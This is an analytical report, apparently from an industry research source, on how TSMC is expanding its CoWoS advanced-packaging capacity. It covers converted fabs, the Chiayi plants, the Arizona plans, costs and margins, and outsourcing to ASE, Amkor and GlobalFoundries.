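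Wei was talking about wafer fabs, which have stricter clean rooms and a much longer manufacturing process than packaging plants. A new packaging plant should be quicker to build, so converting an old factory saves less time than his figures imply.

Converting an old plant also doesn't speed up tool deliveries. In 2026, equipment makers gave a lead time of seven to nine months. If that also applied in 2024, tools ordered when TSMC bought the Innolux plant would have arrived just as the building was ready. Finishing the building sooner would have helped little unless TSMC had ordered the tools before the purchase.

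If TSMC converted the Hsinchu fabs at the same pace as AP8, they would be ready too late for the current shortage. If it emptied them at the end of 2027, the first packaging tools would arrive in August 2028 and production would start between November 2028 and May 2029. Space freed by the end of GaN production in July 2027 could be in use by mid-2028. TSMC could save some time by ordering tools early, since it already owns the buildings. But it would have to clear out working production lines, whereas Innolux's line had been closed for more than seven months before the sale.

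Therefore, neither fab can contribute much, if anything, to the 2 million packaged wafers that CNA reportedly expected in 2027. If CNA's seven plants include Fab 5, the increase by 2027 has to come from the other six.

### The cost to makers of older chips

Closing Fab 2 and Fab 5 removes only a small part of TSMC's capacity. According to TSMC, the company and its subsidiaries could make the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. Its six largest 12-inch sites accounted for more than 13 million of those, and ten other fabs, including Fab 2 and Fab 5, accounted for the remaining 4 million or so. Fab 2 and Fab 5 also make smaller wafers than the 12-inch fabs among those ten.

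Wei said in April that TSMC would still have enough capacity for its existing customers without the converted fabs. But moving production still costs money, because a chip designed for one process often needs a new layout, new masks and months of testing to run on another. For a cheap chip with modest sales, the customer may decide that the work isn't worth it and stop selling the product.

Power-management chips matter most here because AI servers need them too, to convert the electricity supplied to a server into the low voltages that processors use. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said it had extended a 0.18-micrometre process for these chips to 100 volts, partly to support the 48-volt power systems in AI servers. Its largest 12-inch sites offer only processes of 0.13 micrometres and smaller, so the 0.18-micrometre chips probably come from its 8-inch fabs. If TSMC converted Fab 3 or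 Fab 8, it could gain room to package accelerators but lose capacity to make the power-management chips they need.

TSMC has a way to move this work to larger wafers. It describes its 90-nanometre power process as the successor to its 0.18-micrometre process for some products, and it planned to release a design kit for a server version in 2026. Customers would have to redesign their chips to use the 90-nanometre process.

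The closures could worsen a shortage of power-management chips, but they are unlikely to cause a general shortage. Fab 5 specialises in GaN, not in the silicon processes that most of these chips use. Early in 2026 TSMC expected demand for older types of chip to improve, but it also expected new factories, especially in China, to put pressure on foundries elsewhere. That extra capacity is little help to customers who cannot or will not buy from China. They are the most exposed if TSMC closes more 8-inch lines, especially if they make parts for cars or servers, which take a long time to approve.

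## New packaging plants in Chiayi and what the expansion costs

The supply of old factories TSMC can convert is limited, so it is also building new ones. Its largest new packaging site, AP7, is in Chiayi, a county in southern Taiwan. The first plant there began mass production in June 2026. The government had announced the site as a remedy for the AI chip shortage, but the plant is initially packaging phone processors.

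### From CoWoS to iPhone processors

In March 2024 Cheng Wen-tsan, then Taiwan's vice premier, announced that TSMC would build two CoWoS plants in Chiayi, the Taipei Times reported. TSMC had just leased 12 hectares in the local science park. Cheng expected construction to start in May 2024, finish in 2026 and create 3,000 jobs. TSMC confirmed in an emailed statement that it would put advanced packaging there but gave no cost.

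At the time, TSMC expected its packaging capacity to grow by more than 50 percent a year for the next few years. At exactly 50 percent, capacity would grow from an estimated 13,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 66,000 at the end of 2027, a third of what analysts now forecast.

Archaeological remains delayed the first plant, P1, but TSMC had a second plot ready and moved ahead with P2, so Chiayi still produced its first output in 2026. TSMC held an opening ceremony for the site on 4 December 2025, shortly after it began installing tools in P2, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025), citing the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ. P1 was due to receive its tools in 2026 and start mass production in 2027.

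The planned use of each plant changed. The January row in the table comes from a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026).

| Date and source | P1 | P2 | Later plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Cheng | CoWoS | CoWoS | None announced |
| December 2025, MoneyDJ | SoIC | WMCM, for Apple only | SoIC in P3; CoPoS in P4 around the end of 2028 |
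| January 2026, Commercial Times | Not given | WMCM first, with SoIC and 2.5D packaging to follow | CoPoS by the end of 2028, plant not given |
| Mid-2026, press reports on the whole site | WMCM first, then SoIC and CoWoS | Same | Not given |

TSMC has not confirmed any of these assignments. The reports agree that P2 will start with WMCM but differ on whether it will package AI chips. If MoneyDJ's sources are right that P2 is for Apple alone, Chiayi will add nothing to the supply of AI accelerators before P1 opens in 2027. P1 would then provide SoIC, but accelerators built from stacked dies still need CoWoS capacity.

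TSMC had several possible reasons to change the plan. Five months after the Chiayi announcement, it bought the Innolux factory in Tainan, which offered a faster way to add CoWoS capacity. Apple needed WMCM in time for the iPhone 18. MoneyDJ's sources also said that outside packaging companies could not easily copy SoIC. TSMC can outsource some CoWoS work when its own lines are full, so it makes sense to reserve new clean rooms for SoIC.

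Reports from July 2026 differ on how much of the site was running. Focus Taiwan reported that the first two plants had both begun mass production in June. Dow Jones, in a story carried by Morningstar, reported that one plant was in production and another was preparing to start. The Dow Jones account better fits P1's tool schedule. The difference may come from translation, since a phrase in the summary of CNA's Chinese report could mean either one plant or both.

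If construction began in May 2024 as planned, Chiayi took 25 months to reach mass production. AP8, the converted LCD factory, was forecast to begin output 10 to 16 months after TSMC bought it. Building from scratch therefore took roughly 9 to 15 months longer.

### The second phase of the science park

The word "phase" has two meanings in reports on Chiayi. The government is developing the science park in two phases, each a large block of land, while the trade press also calls TSMC's individual plants phases. The plants known as P1 and P2 are both in the park's first phase.

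Work on the second phase, which covers about 90 hectares, began on 12 July 2026, and the government expects to finish the infrastructure by 2031. Wu Cheng-wen, whose council oversees the science parks, described it as a packaging cluster led by TSMC, so some of the land is probably for other companies. According to the Commercial Times, the site has room for about six packaging plants. Adding P1 and P2 makes eight, which matches MoneyDJ's count for the whole of AP7. But MoneyDJ's figure of 15,000 square metres for the site must be wrong, because TSMC leased eight times that area for the first two plants alone.

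Reports differ on whether TSMC's second phase has two or three plants. Three is better supported, because a named official gave that number at the groundbreaking ceremony and CNA reported it in both Chinese and English. If the count of two leaves out the plant reportedly started in June, both counts give Chiayi a total of five plants: two from the first phase, one already under way and two still to begin.

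None of the plants in the second phase is likely to add capacity in 2027. If a plant started in July 2026 took as long as the first one, it would begin mass production in August 2028. The reported target for CoPoS is the end of 2028, which allows about four more months for a process that TSMC has never run in volume. TSMC can open plants before the whole park is finished in 2031, but each one needs roads, power and water first.

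Wu expected companies in the park's two phases to produce output worth more than NT$300 billion ($9.35 billion) a year once everything is running. That is less than TSMC's packaging business alone earned in 2025. Either the estimate is cautious or much of the park will do low-priced work.

### What sets the pace of a new plant

TSMC needs land before it can build, and in Chiayi the government releases land in large blocks after a series of reviews. The second phase passed its second preliminary review on 12 January 2026, six months before the groundbreaking. Land can still cause delays after it is approved, as it did at P1.

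Electricity is a concern for all of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. When an analyst asked about power for data centres on TSMC's January 2026 call, Wei said he worried about "the electricity in Taiwan first". A packaging plant needs less power than a leading-edge fab because it has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, but both draw on the same grid. Packaging also uses a lot of purified water for plating, polishing and sawing. Dow Jones reported that the second phase would include reservoirs and wastewater treatment.

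Cheng's estimate of 3,000 jobs works out to 1,500 per plant, so five plants would need 7,500 workers. Taibao, the town around the site, has about 40,000 people, so TSMC will have to recruit from much further away. In September 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said the company planned a three-hectare centre in Kaohsiung to train packaging engineers and test new tools and materials, IntelliNews reported. He expected the centre to make that testing 25 to 50 percent more efficient. If that means testing would be 25 to 50 percent faster, a tool approval that now takes six months would take between four and five.

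In January, sources told the Commercial Times that equipment was the main obstacle to expanding packaging and that Taiwanese toolmakers were already working at full capacity. They singled out machines for physical vapour deposition, which coat a wafer with a thin film of metal in a vacuum. Copper grows on this film during plating, so a plating line cannot run without it.

By July 2026 equipment makers were quoting seven to nine months from order to shipment. Installation and approval took another 6 to 11 months at P2, which received its first tools in the second half of 2025 and reached mass production in June 2026. At that pace, tools ordered in July 2026 would start producing between August 2027 and March 2028, 13 to 20 months after the order. TSMC can add tools to a running plant faster than it can equip an empty one, but it still has little time to spare if it is to reach the forecast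 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027.

TSMC can overlap some of these steps by ordering tools while a building is still under construction, but a delay like the one at P1 would then leave it with expensive machines and nowhere to install them.

### How many plants TSMC is building

TSMC's count of plants under construction worldwide rose from 18 in May 2026 to 25 in September. The totals combine wafer fabs and packaging plants, and TSMC has not published a breakdown.

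Reports of the October results call differ on the total number of plants Wei gave. *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reported that he said nearly 25. Wallstreetcn's article on the call gives nearly 25 in its summary but nearly 20 in its transcript, which then lists 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, for a total of 18 or 19. The larger number may include projects at an earlier stage, or projects that are not separate factories.

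The figure of 13 for Taiwan is more consistent. Wei gave it in July and October, and TSMC's Cliff Hou in September. But Wei described the 13 as plants for "the next several years", so some may exist only as plans. Chiayi could account for four of them: P1 and the three that Wu announced.

Hou also said that TSMC was expanding five times faster than usual, comparing the 25 plants under construction with the five or six it used to add each year. This probably exaggerates the change, because if each plant takes two to three years to build, TSMC would finish about 8 to 12 a year, roughly twice the old rate.

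### What packaging costs

TSMC sets aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. In January, the Commercial Times reported a narrower range of 10 to 15 percent for packaging and masks, which would be $6 billion to $9.6 billion of the current budget.

Wei told Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs that TSMC doesn't separate out packaging spending because it needs to move money between bottlenecks. That is a good reason not to publish a detailed forecast, but it doesn't explain why TSMC can't report what it spent once the year is over. A separate figure would help customers and competitors estimate TSMC's packaging capacity and costs, which may be another reason to withhold it.

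Packaging spending is also hard to separate from front-end spending, because TSMC counts SoIC as front-end work and some tools can serve either stage. TSMC's board groups spending differently again. When it approved $14.98 billion in November 2025, it put packaging in the same category as older and specialised chip processes and listed buildings separately, according to TSMC's announcement. Outsiders cannot combine the two groupings to work out what packaging alone costs.

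The budget sets a rough upper limit on the cost of new capacity. Analysts expect TSMC to add about 60,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026. If the whole $6 billion to $12.8 billion went towards that increase, each additional 1,000 wafers a month would cost $100 million to $213 million. Over five years, at eight Rubin packages per wafer, that capacity would produce 480,000 accelerators. The investment would come to $210 to $440 per accelerator, much less than the $3,800 of dies and memory in the older B200. The true figure is probably lower because the same money also pays for testers, masks, SoIC and WMCM.

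A packaging plant costs less than a leading-edge fab mainly because it can use older, simpler tools. The process also has far fewer steps, so the plant needs fewer machines for each wafer.

Relative to revenue, the difference in capital needs between packaging and chipmaking may be small, although Yu assumed that packaging needs less and Wei did not dispute this. TSMC expects to spend about 35 percent of its 2026 revenue on capital projects. Packaging will be below that average only if its share of the capital budget is smaller than its share of revenue. In January, TSMC forecast that packaging's revenue share would be in the low teens, so packaging would be below the average if it took 10 percent of the budget but above it at 20 percent. A fast-growing business also looks more capital-intensive than a stable one because it buys tools before it earns anything from them.

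### Revenue and margin

The packaging dollar figures in the table are TSMC's total revenue multiplied by the share it gave for packaging. The 2026 row uses the October forecast of 44 percent growth and a range of 11 to 13 percent for "low teens."

| Year | Total revenue | Packaging's share | Packaging revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $90 billion | About 8% | About $7 billion |
| 2025 | $122 billion | Slightly over 10% | Over $12 billion |
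| 2026, forecast | $176 billion | Low teens | $19 billion to $23 billion |

Packaging revenue would therefore roughly triple in two years. The 2026 share is the least certain input, because TSMC gave that figure when it still expected total revenue to grow by only about 30 percent.

TSMC does not report a profit margin for packaging. In July 2024 it told analysts that packaging's gross margin was improving and close to the company average. That average has since risen from 56.1 percent in 2024 to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and packaging may not have kept up. Even a large gap would have little effect on the company average. If packaging made up 12 percent of revenue and earned a margin of 56 percent, the rest of the company would need a margin of 67.8 percent for the average to be 66.4 percent.

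Packaging is worth more to TSMC than the profit it earns directly, because it also helps sell wafers, which bring in most of the revenue. So TSMC could justify building packaging plants even if they earned much less than its fabs.

### The October budget

On 15 October TSMC left its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Huang's prepared remarks did not repeat how the budget was divided, so the July range for packaging is still the latest. TSMC spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters together, so its spending in the first and fourth quarters would have to total at least $30.5 billion to reach the bottom of the budget range.

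Huang said it was too early to give a budget for 2027. Wallstreetcn cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average forecast of $75 billion from analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. If packaging and the items grouped with it keep the same share, they would account for $7.5 billion to $18 billion.

A January forecast of TSMC's capital spending on packaging now looks too low. Investors cited by the Commercial Times expected that spending to grow by 24 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, or 54 percent in total. Over the same period, the CoWoS capacity that TSMC adds each year is estimated to rise by 84 percent, from 38,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 70,000 in 2027. Both forecasts could be right only if the cost of each added wafer fell by about a sixth, but tool prices are rising. In July Wei named inflation as the second reason for raising the 2026 budget,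 after growing demand.

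## Packaging plants in Arizona

TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in volume in Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2024, but it has no packaging plant there. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) cites a Reuters report that most of the chips TSMC makes in Arizona for Nvidia and Apple still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC is planning packaging plants on the Phoenix site, and the packaging company Amkor is building one nearby. None is likely to open before 2028.

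### A wafer's trip to Taiwan

*TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Phoenix site makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Finished wafers go to a CoWoS plant in Taiwan, which packages their dies with HBM stacks, mostly from South Korea. After final testing, the accelerators go to a server assembler. If the assembler is in North America, the dies cross the Pacific a second time.

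TSMC does not publish the cost of this trip, but a rough estimate puts the round trip at well under 1 percent of the cost of producing an accelerator. A box of 25 wafers holds dies for up to 800 B200 accelerators and might weigh 15 kilograms with its packing. At an assumed $10 per kilogram for air freight, the flight costs about 19 cents per accelerator. If shipping and customs take a week, interest at 10 percent a year on the $900 of dies in each accelerator adds about $1.70. If the return also takes a week, interest on the finished part, which cost about $6,400 to make, adds about $12.

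The trip also has little effect on supply. It delays each accelerator by a week or two, but once wafers are arriving steadily, it doesn't change the number finished each month. The shortage is of CoWoS lines anywhere, although Zuhair's article on the CNA report called the lack of US packaging a huge bottleneck for TSMC's Arizona fabs. Wafers from Phoenix and Tainan join the same queue, and a new line in Chiayi would shorten it as much as one in Arizona.

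Packaging in Arizona will probably cost more than it saves in air freight. In July 2026 TSMC expected its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. On forecast 2026 revenue of $176 billion, 2 to 3 points would be $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion. That estimate covers wafer fabs in several countries, so it is only a loose guide to packaging costs. Even so, TSMC probably needs a reason other than freight savings to package chips in the United States. In January, Wei said the company's overseas decisions depended on government support and on customers, who valued "some geographic flexibility".

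Many of the chips made in Phoenix do not need CoWoS. Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips in 2026 for its iPhones, iPads, watches and other products, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

### Two packaging plants and a further $100 billion

In 2024 TSMC planned to build three wafer fabs in Arizona for $65 billion. In March 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion, for six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 Wei announced another $100 billion for more wafer fabs and packaging plants, bringing the total to $265 billion.

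Wei gave few details of the July addition. He told Sunny Lin of UBS that TSMC would probably build four or more additional fabs, and confirmed that this number included both front-end and back-end plants. When another analyst asked whether TSMC would spend the money over three years or five, Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

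Faisal reported in December that the finished site would have 12 fabrication and packaging plants, which matches the earlier announcements of six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and four additional plants. TSMC has not said how many of the four additional plants will do packaging.

The total came into dispute on 4 December 2026, when TSMC held a groundbreaking ceremony for its fifth Arizona wafer fab. Wei mentioned a $100 billion investment on stage, and President Trump said it took the total to $365 billion. The White House repeated that figure in a press release, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion and that Wei had been referring to the money he announced in July. TSMC's figure is the better one to use, because the company decides what it will spend and contradicted the president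 despite having a reason not to.

Taiwan's investment regulator has approved some of the money for the first packaging plant. In July, it allowed TSMC to put $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary for a wafer fab and the packaging plant, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026). The wafer fab will probably take most of the $20 billion.

### When the first plant could open

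TSMC executives said at a conference in California in April 2026 that the company had broken ground on the first packaging plant, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, a local report citing Reuters. Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, told Reuters that the company still aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking there before 2029. In December TSMC said only that early construction had started in 2026.

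The table shows how the plans changed. Its first two rows come from a report published on the hardware site TechPowerUp and from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025), which cites MoneyDJ.

| Date | Source | Progress on the first plant | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | TechPowerUp | Construction to start in 2028 | Not given |
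| August 2025 | MoneyDJ | Site preparation under way; construction from the second half of 2026 | By 2028 |
| December 2025 | Liberty Times | First tools possible by the end of 2027 | Not given |
| January 2026 | TSMC | Applying for construction permits | Not given |
| April 2026 | TSMC | Ground broken | Before 2029 |
| April 2026 | CNA, in Zuhair | Not given | 2030, for two plants |
| December 2026 | TSMC | Early construction started in 2026 | Not given |

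The dates of 2029 and 2030 are compatible because Zhang's is a deadline for the first CoWoS production in Arizona, while CNA's is for mass production at both plants. Zhang's wording implies the end of 2028, slightly earlier than the "by 2029" in some reports. His date is the better guide to the first plant because he is a named executive, but it is only a goal.

TSMC's record in Taiwan suggests that the goal is achievable. The first plant in Chiayi to open took about 25 months from the planned start of construction to mass production. At the same pace from April 2026, mass production in Arizona would begin in May 2028, seven months ahead of the goal. In December 2025 the Liberty Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that TSMC would save time by putting the packaging plant on land it had set aside for its sixth wafer fab, and that tools could arrive by the end of 2027. If they do, and installation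 and approval take 6 to 11 months as they did in Chiayi, production would start between June and November 2028.

Arizona could still be slower than Taiwan. TSMC already has packaging engineers in Taiwan to staff a new plant there, but it would have to train engineers or transfer them to Phoenix. The Arizona plant will also compete with TSMC's wafer fabs for workers who install tools. The third Arizona fab is due to receive its first tools in September 2027, only a few months before the packaging plant (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

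MoneyDJ reported in 2025 that the first plant would handle SoIC and "chip on wafer" work, and the second would handle CoPoS, a planned process that uses square panels. Chip on wafer is only the first half of CoWoS, so if TSMC keeps to that plan, another company, perhaps Amkor, would have to mount the modules on their substrates. Zhang spoke of CoWoS as a whole, so TSMC may have widened the plan since that report.

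TSMC has not announced a capacity for either plant. Zuhair expects the plants to supply a large part of TSMC's total output, so they would have to be very large. Even a plant as big as AP8 in Tainan, at 40,000 wafers a month, would equal only about 15 percent of the 260,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley forecasts for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2028.

Arizona's fabs could easily fill a plant of that size. The second fab could make dies for Rubin from 2027. At the ratio Morgan Stanley's figures imply, 10,000 wafers of those dies a month would need about 16,000 wafers of packaging. The dies would have to go to Taiwan for packaging until at least 2028.

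### Amkor's plant in Peoria

Amkor, one of the largest OSATs, is building a packaging and test plant in Peoria, next to Phoenix. It plans to finish construction by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC targets 2029 advanced packaging plant in Arizona to support AI demand* (2026). Amkor's plant could open most of a year before TSMC's own.

Amkor announced an investment of about $2 billion in its Arizona packaging project in 2023. When it broke ground in October 2025, it raised the figure to $7 billion over two phases. The expanded plan includes about 70,000 square metres of clean room and up to 3,000 jobs.

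The US Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million in December 2024 under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. That is about 6 percent of Amkor's enlarged investment. A 35 percent federal tax credit on qualifying spending could be worth more than the grant.

In October 2024, Amkor and TSMC signed a memorandum of understanding under which TSMC would buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Peoria for customers whose wafers come from the Phoenix fabs. The companies said they would choose the processes together and named CoWoS and InFO as candidates. InFO is TSMC's older packaging process for phones.

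The choice between them matters for AI because Apple will be the Peoria plant's first and largest customer. A line that packages iPhone processors would bring work back from Taiwan but, like WMCM in Chiayi, would add no capacity for accelerators. In April 2026, a year and a half after the memorandum, SemiMedia reported that Amkor and TSMC were still working out the details. Amkor has a firm date for its building, but the number of accelerators it will package for TSMC is unknown.

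### What wafer fabs add to US supply security

The US government has supported TSMC's Arizona fabs largely on security grounds. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC* (2024), Biden said his policies were bringing critical technologies back to the country to "bolster our national and economic security". NIST, the federal agency that runs the subsidy programme, noted that most of TSMC's customers for leading-edge chips are American and said the award would encourage a reliable domestic supply for AI. At the December 2026 ceremony, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego said each new fab made the United States less dependent on foreign countries, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

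The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* says that Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the company finishes the fabs it has announced, and calls the result an "independent" manufacturing cluster. The 30 percent figure covers only wafers.

Without packaging plants in Arizona, TSMC's fabs there protect the supply of accelerators against only some disruptions. Dies from Arizona could keep the CoWoS lines in Taiwan running if an earthquake damaged TSMC's wafer fabs on the island but spared its packaging plants. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fabs could go on making dies but would have almost nowhere to send them. Packaging companies in other countries have some suitable lines, and Intel has packaging plants in the United States, but customers would have to redesign and test their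 packages before switching to a different process. Phone chips would be easier to move because more companies can package them.

Packaging plants are quicker and cheaper to build than wafer fabs, so supporters of the fabs can argue that it was reasonable for the government to start with wafers and leave packaging for later. The government did not ignore packaging, either. NIST said in 2024 that TSMC had committed to supporting advanced packaging in the United States, and the two plants and the agreement with Amkor are steps toward that.

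This reply is convincing only if the packaging plants open before a crisis. Equipping a plant during one would take much longer than the usual 13 to 20 months. Some of the toolmakers are Taiwanese, as are most of the engineers who know how to run CoWoS, and a blockade would cut the United States off from both.

Plants in Arizona would still depend on parts from Asia. A plant packaging 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month could make about 80,000 Rubin accelerators, which would need 640,000 HBM stacks. Nvidia has a multi-year agreement to buy HBM4 from SK Hynix of South Korea, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. SK Hynix plans to assemble HBM in Indiana, but the memory dies inside the stacks would still come from South Korea. The substrates also come mostly from Asia and depend on Japanese materials.

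Relying on Japan and South Korea is less risky than relying on Taiwan for everything, since a blockade of Taiwan would not necessarily stop shipments from the other two. Companies can also stockpile parts. If each accelerator needs $2,900 of memory, as the B200 does, a three-month supply of HBM for 80,000 accelerators a month would cost about $700 million, which is small compared with the $265 billion programme. But as long as memory makers sell all the HBM they can produce, stockpiling it leaves less for the accelerators being built now.

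## CoWoS work done by ASE, GlobalFoundries and other suppliers

TSMC can also add packaging capacity by paying other companies to do some of the work. CoWoS suits this because the work can move to another factory between steps, such as after the interposer wafer is finished or after the module is moulded and sawn.

### Which steps TSMC passes on

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Making silicon interposers | TSMC and Vanguard; GlobalFoundries from 2028 |
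| Testing dies before assembly | TSMC and OSATs, including ASE |
| Attaching dies to the interposer (chip on wafer) | Mostly TSMC; ASE on a small scale |
| Mounting the module on its substrate | TSMC and OSATs, including ASE |
| Final test | TSMC and OSATs; ASE planned to start in the second half of 2026 |

The final steps were the easiest to outsource. Mounting a module on a substrate is a larger and more delicate version of a job that OSATs have done for decades. The solder joints are much farther apart than those between the dies and the interposer, and the work needs no wafer-fab tools. Final test is also an established business for OSATs.

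These steps are probably less profitable, too. ASE's packaging and testing business had a gross margin of 27.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 67.7 percent for TSMC as a whole. A company short of clean rooms has good reason to use them for its most profitable work. Chip-on-wafer assembly is also the part of CoWoS that competitors find hardest to copy, and to outsource it, TSMC would have to teach a partner how to do it.

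Mounting is getting harder, however, because Rubin has reached the size at which TSMC's engineers expected warpage to make this step the bottleneck.

Outsourcing the final steps of CoWoS raises the number of wafers TSMC can process only when TSMC fills the freed space with more chip-on-wafer tools. If its chip-on-wafer lines can handle 130,000 wafers a month, a partner that doubles its mounting capacity adds no output unless finished modules are waiting for substrates. Only a partner that attaches dies to interposers itself adds wafer capacity immediately.

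### ASE and SPIL

ASE Technology Holding owns ASE and SPIL, and the figures here cover the whole group. It reports its most advanced work as LEAP (leading-edge advanced packaging), which also includes testing. Chief operating officer Tien Wu said in February 2026 that LEAP brought in $0.6 billion in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, according to *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript on the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog.

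ASE has raised its forecast for 2026 LEAP revenue several times. In October 2025 it expected at least $1 billion more than in 2025, or $2.6 billion in total, according to StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. It raised the forecast to $3.2 billion in February and to more than $3.5 billion in April. In July chief financial officer Joseph Tung raised it by another $200 million, to about $3.7 billion, and said ASE aimed to double LEAP revenue in 2027 (StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). That would be about $7.4 billion. By comparison, TSMC's packaging revenue for 2026 is likely to be $19 billion to $23 billion.

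Most of ASE's LEAP revenue comes from individual steps rather than complete packages. In February, Wu expected about 75 percent of it to come from packaging and 25 percent from testing. StatementDog's summary of the call puts "full process" work, in which ASE does both the chip-on-wafer assembly and the mounting, at 10 percent of the total. At the February target of $3.2 billion, packaging would bring in $2.4 billion, including about $0.3 billion from full process work. Most of the other $2.1 billion presumably comes from mounting other companies' modules on substrates.

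Tung confirmed in July that full process was on track for about $300 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the new LEAP total. The annual figure understates how fast this business was growing by the end of the year. According to an AI-generated summary of the April call from MarketBeat (2026), ASE was still tuning and qualifying the large, matched sets of equipment the lines need, and expected output to rise mainly in the fourth quarter.

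Analysts differ on ASE's progress. Morgan Stanley cut its AMD forecast in September, partly because suppliers other than TSMC were expanding slowly. In November a Taiwanese broker found that ASE's LEAP capacity had come online faster than expected, according to SETN's *LEAP放量吞CPU大單 ！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元* (2026). Both could be right, because LEAP is mostly mounting and testing, while AMD needs complete packages for its server processors.

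Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested on the July call that ASE was getting some full-process work because TSMC was leaving older kinds of CoWoS to it. His reading fits the orders for server processors that DIGITIMES reported going to ASE, SPIL and Amkor in November. Those processors are a good first product for an OSAT because they have no HBM, so a failed package costs less than a failed accelerator.

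ASE also has its own packaging process, FOCoS (fan-out chip on substrate), which connects dies through a layer of fine wiring without a full silicon interposer. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that several customers were considering FOCoS because CoWoS was in short supply, and that progress was possible from the second half of 2026. A customer that adopts FOCoS no longer depends on TSMC for packaging but must redesign and requalify its package.

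### What ASE is spending

ASE raised its 2026 capital budget from $8.5 billion to $10.5 billion in July, according to TrendForce's *ASE Again Raises 2026 CapEx to Record US$10.5B* (2026). It spent $5.5 billion in 2025. About $4 billion of the new budget is for buildings and facilities, and $6.5 billion is for equipment. Of the equipment money, 70 percent, or roughly $4.6 billion, is for leading-edge work.

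ASE's total budget is comparable to what TSMC has set aside for packaging and related items, although ASE's also covers ordinary packaging. If the leading-edge equipment supports the $3.7 billion of extra LEAP revenue planned for 2027, ASE is spending about $1.20 on tools for each dollar of new annual sales, before paying for buildings. Outsourcing shifts this expense from TSMC to its suppliers.

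ASE does not give its CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. Its packaging and testing lines ran at 80 to 85 percent of capacity in the second quarter. Kenneth Hsiang, the group's head of investor relations, said the lines were very close to full, apart from equipment still entering service, and that near-term growth depended on how fast ASE could install equipment and complete its buildings.

To save time, ASE has bought existing factories from a partner, some with clean rooms already installed, much as TSMC did in Tainan. Its third-quarter revenue rose 44.8 percent from a year earlier to NT$244.16 billion, about half of it from packaging of all kinds (EconoTimes, *ASE Technology Q3 Revenue Rises 44.8% as Packaging Accounts for About Half*, 2026). ASE also has pricing power. It expects the gross margin of its packaging and testing business to stay above 30 percent in 2027, a level it used to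 treat as a ceiling (Han, *ASE expects packaging and testing margins to stay above 30%*, 2026).

### Interposers from older fabs

An interposer contains wiring and capacitors but no transistors, so it suits an older fab. The fab can do without the newest lithography machines and the many steps that form transistors, but it needs equipment to etch and fill deep holes, and scanners that can accurately stitch neighbouring exposures together.

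The work also appeals to the fab's owner, because accelerators use a lot of interposer wafers and makers of older chips face growing price competition from China. Moving interposer production elsewhere frees TSMC's clean rooms for other work.

On 8 October 2026 GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, announced a $2 billion agreement to make silicon interposers for TSMC. It will add capacity at its fab in Malta, New York, and expects volume production to start rising in the first half of 2028. The agreement runs for an initial five years and allows for later expansion, according to the company's release (carried by Design & Reuse as *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*). GlobalFoundries' shares rose by as much as 7 percent on the news (Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies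 after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026)).

The release gives no wafer count. Spread evenly over five years, $2 billion is $400 million a year. If a finished interposer wafer costs $2,000, a guess based on the usual price of 65-nanometre wafers, that would buy about 17,000 wafers a month. This is about 6 percent of the 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month that Morgan Stanley forecasts for TSMC at the end of 2028. The number would be lower if part of the $2 billion pays for new equipment.

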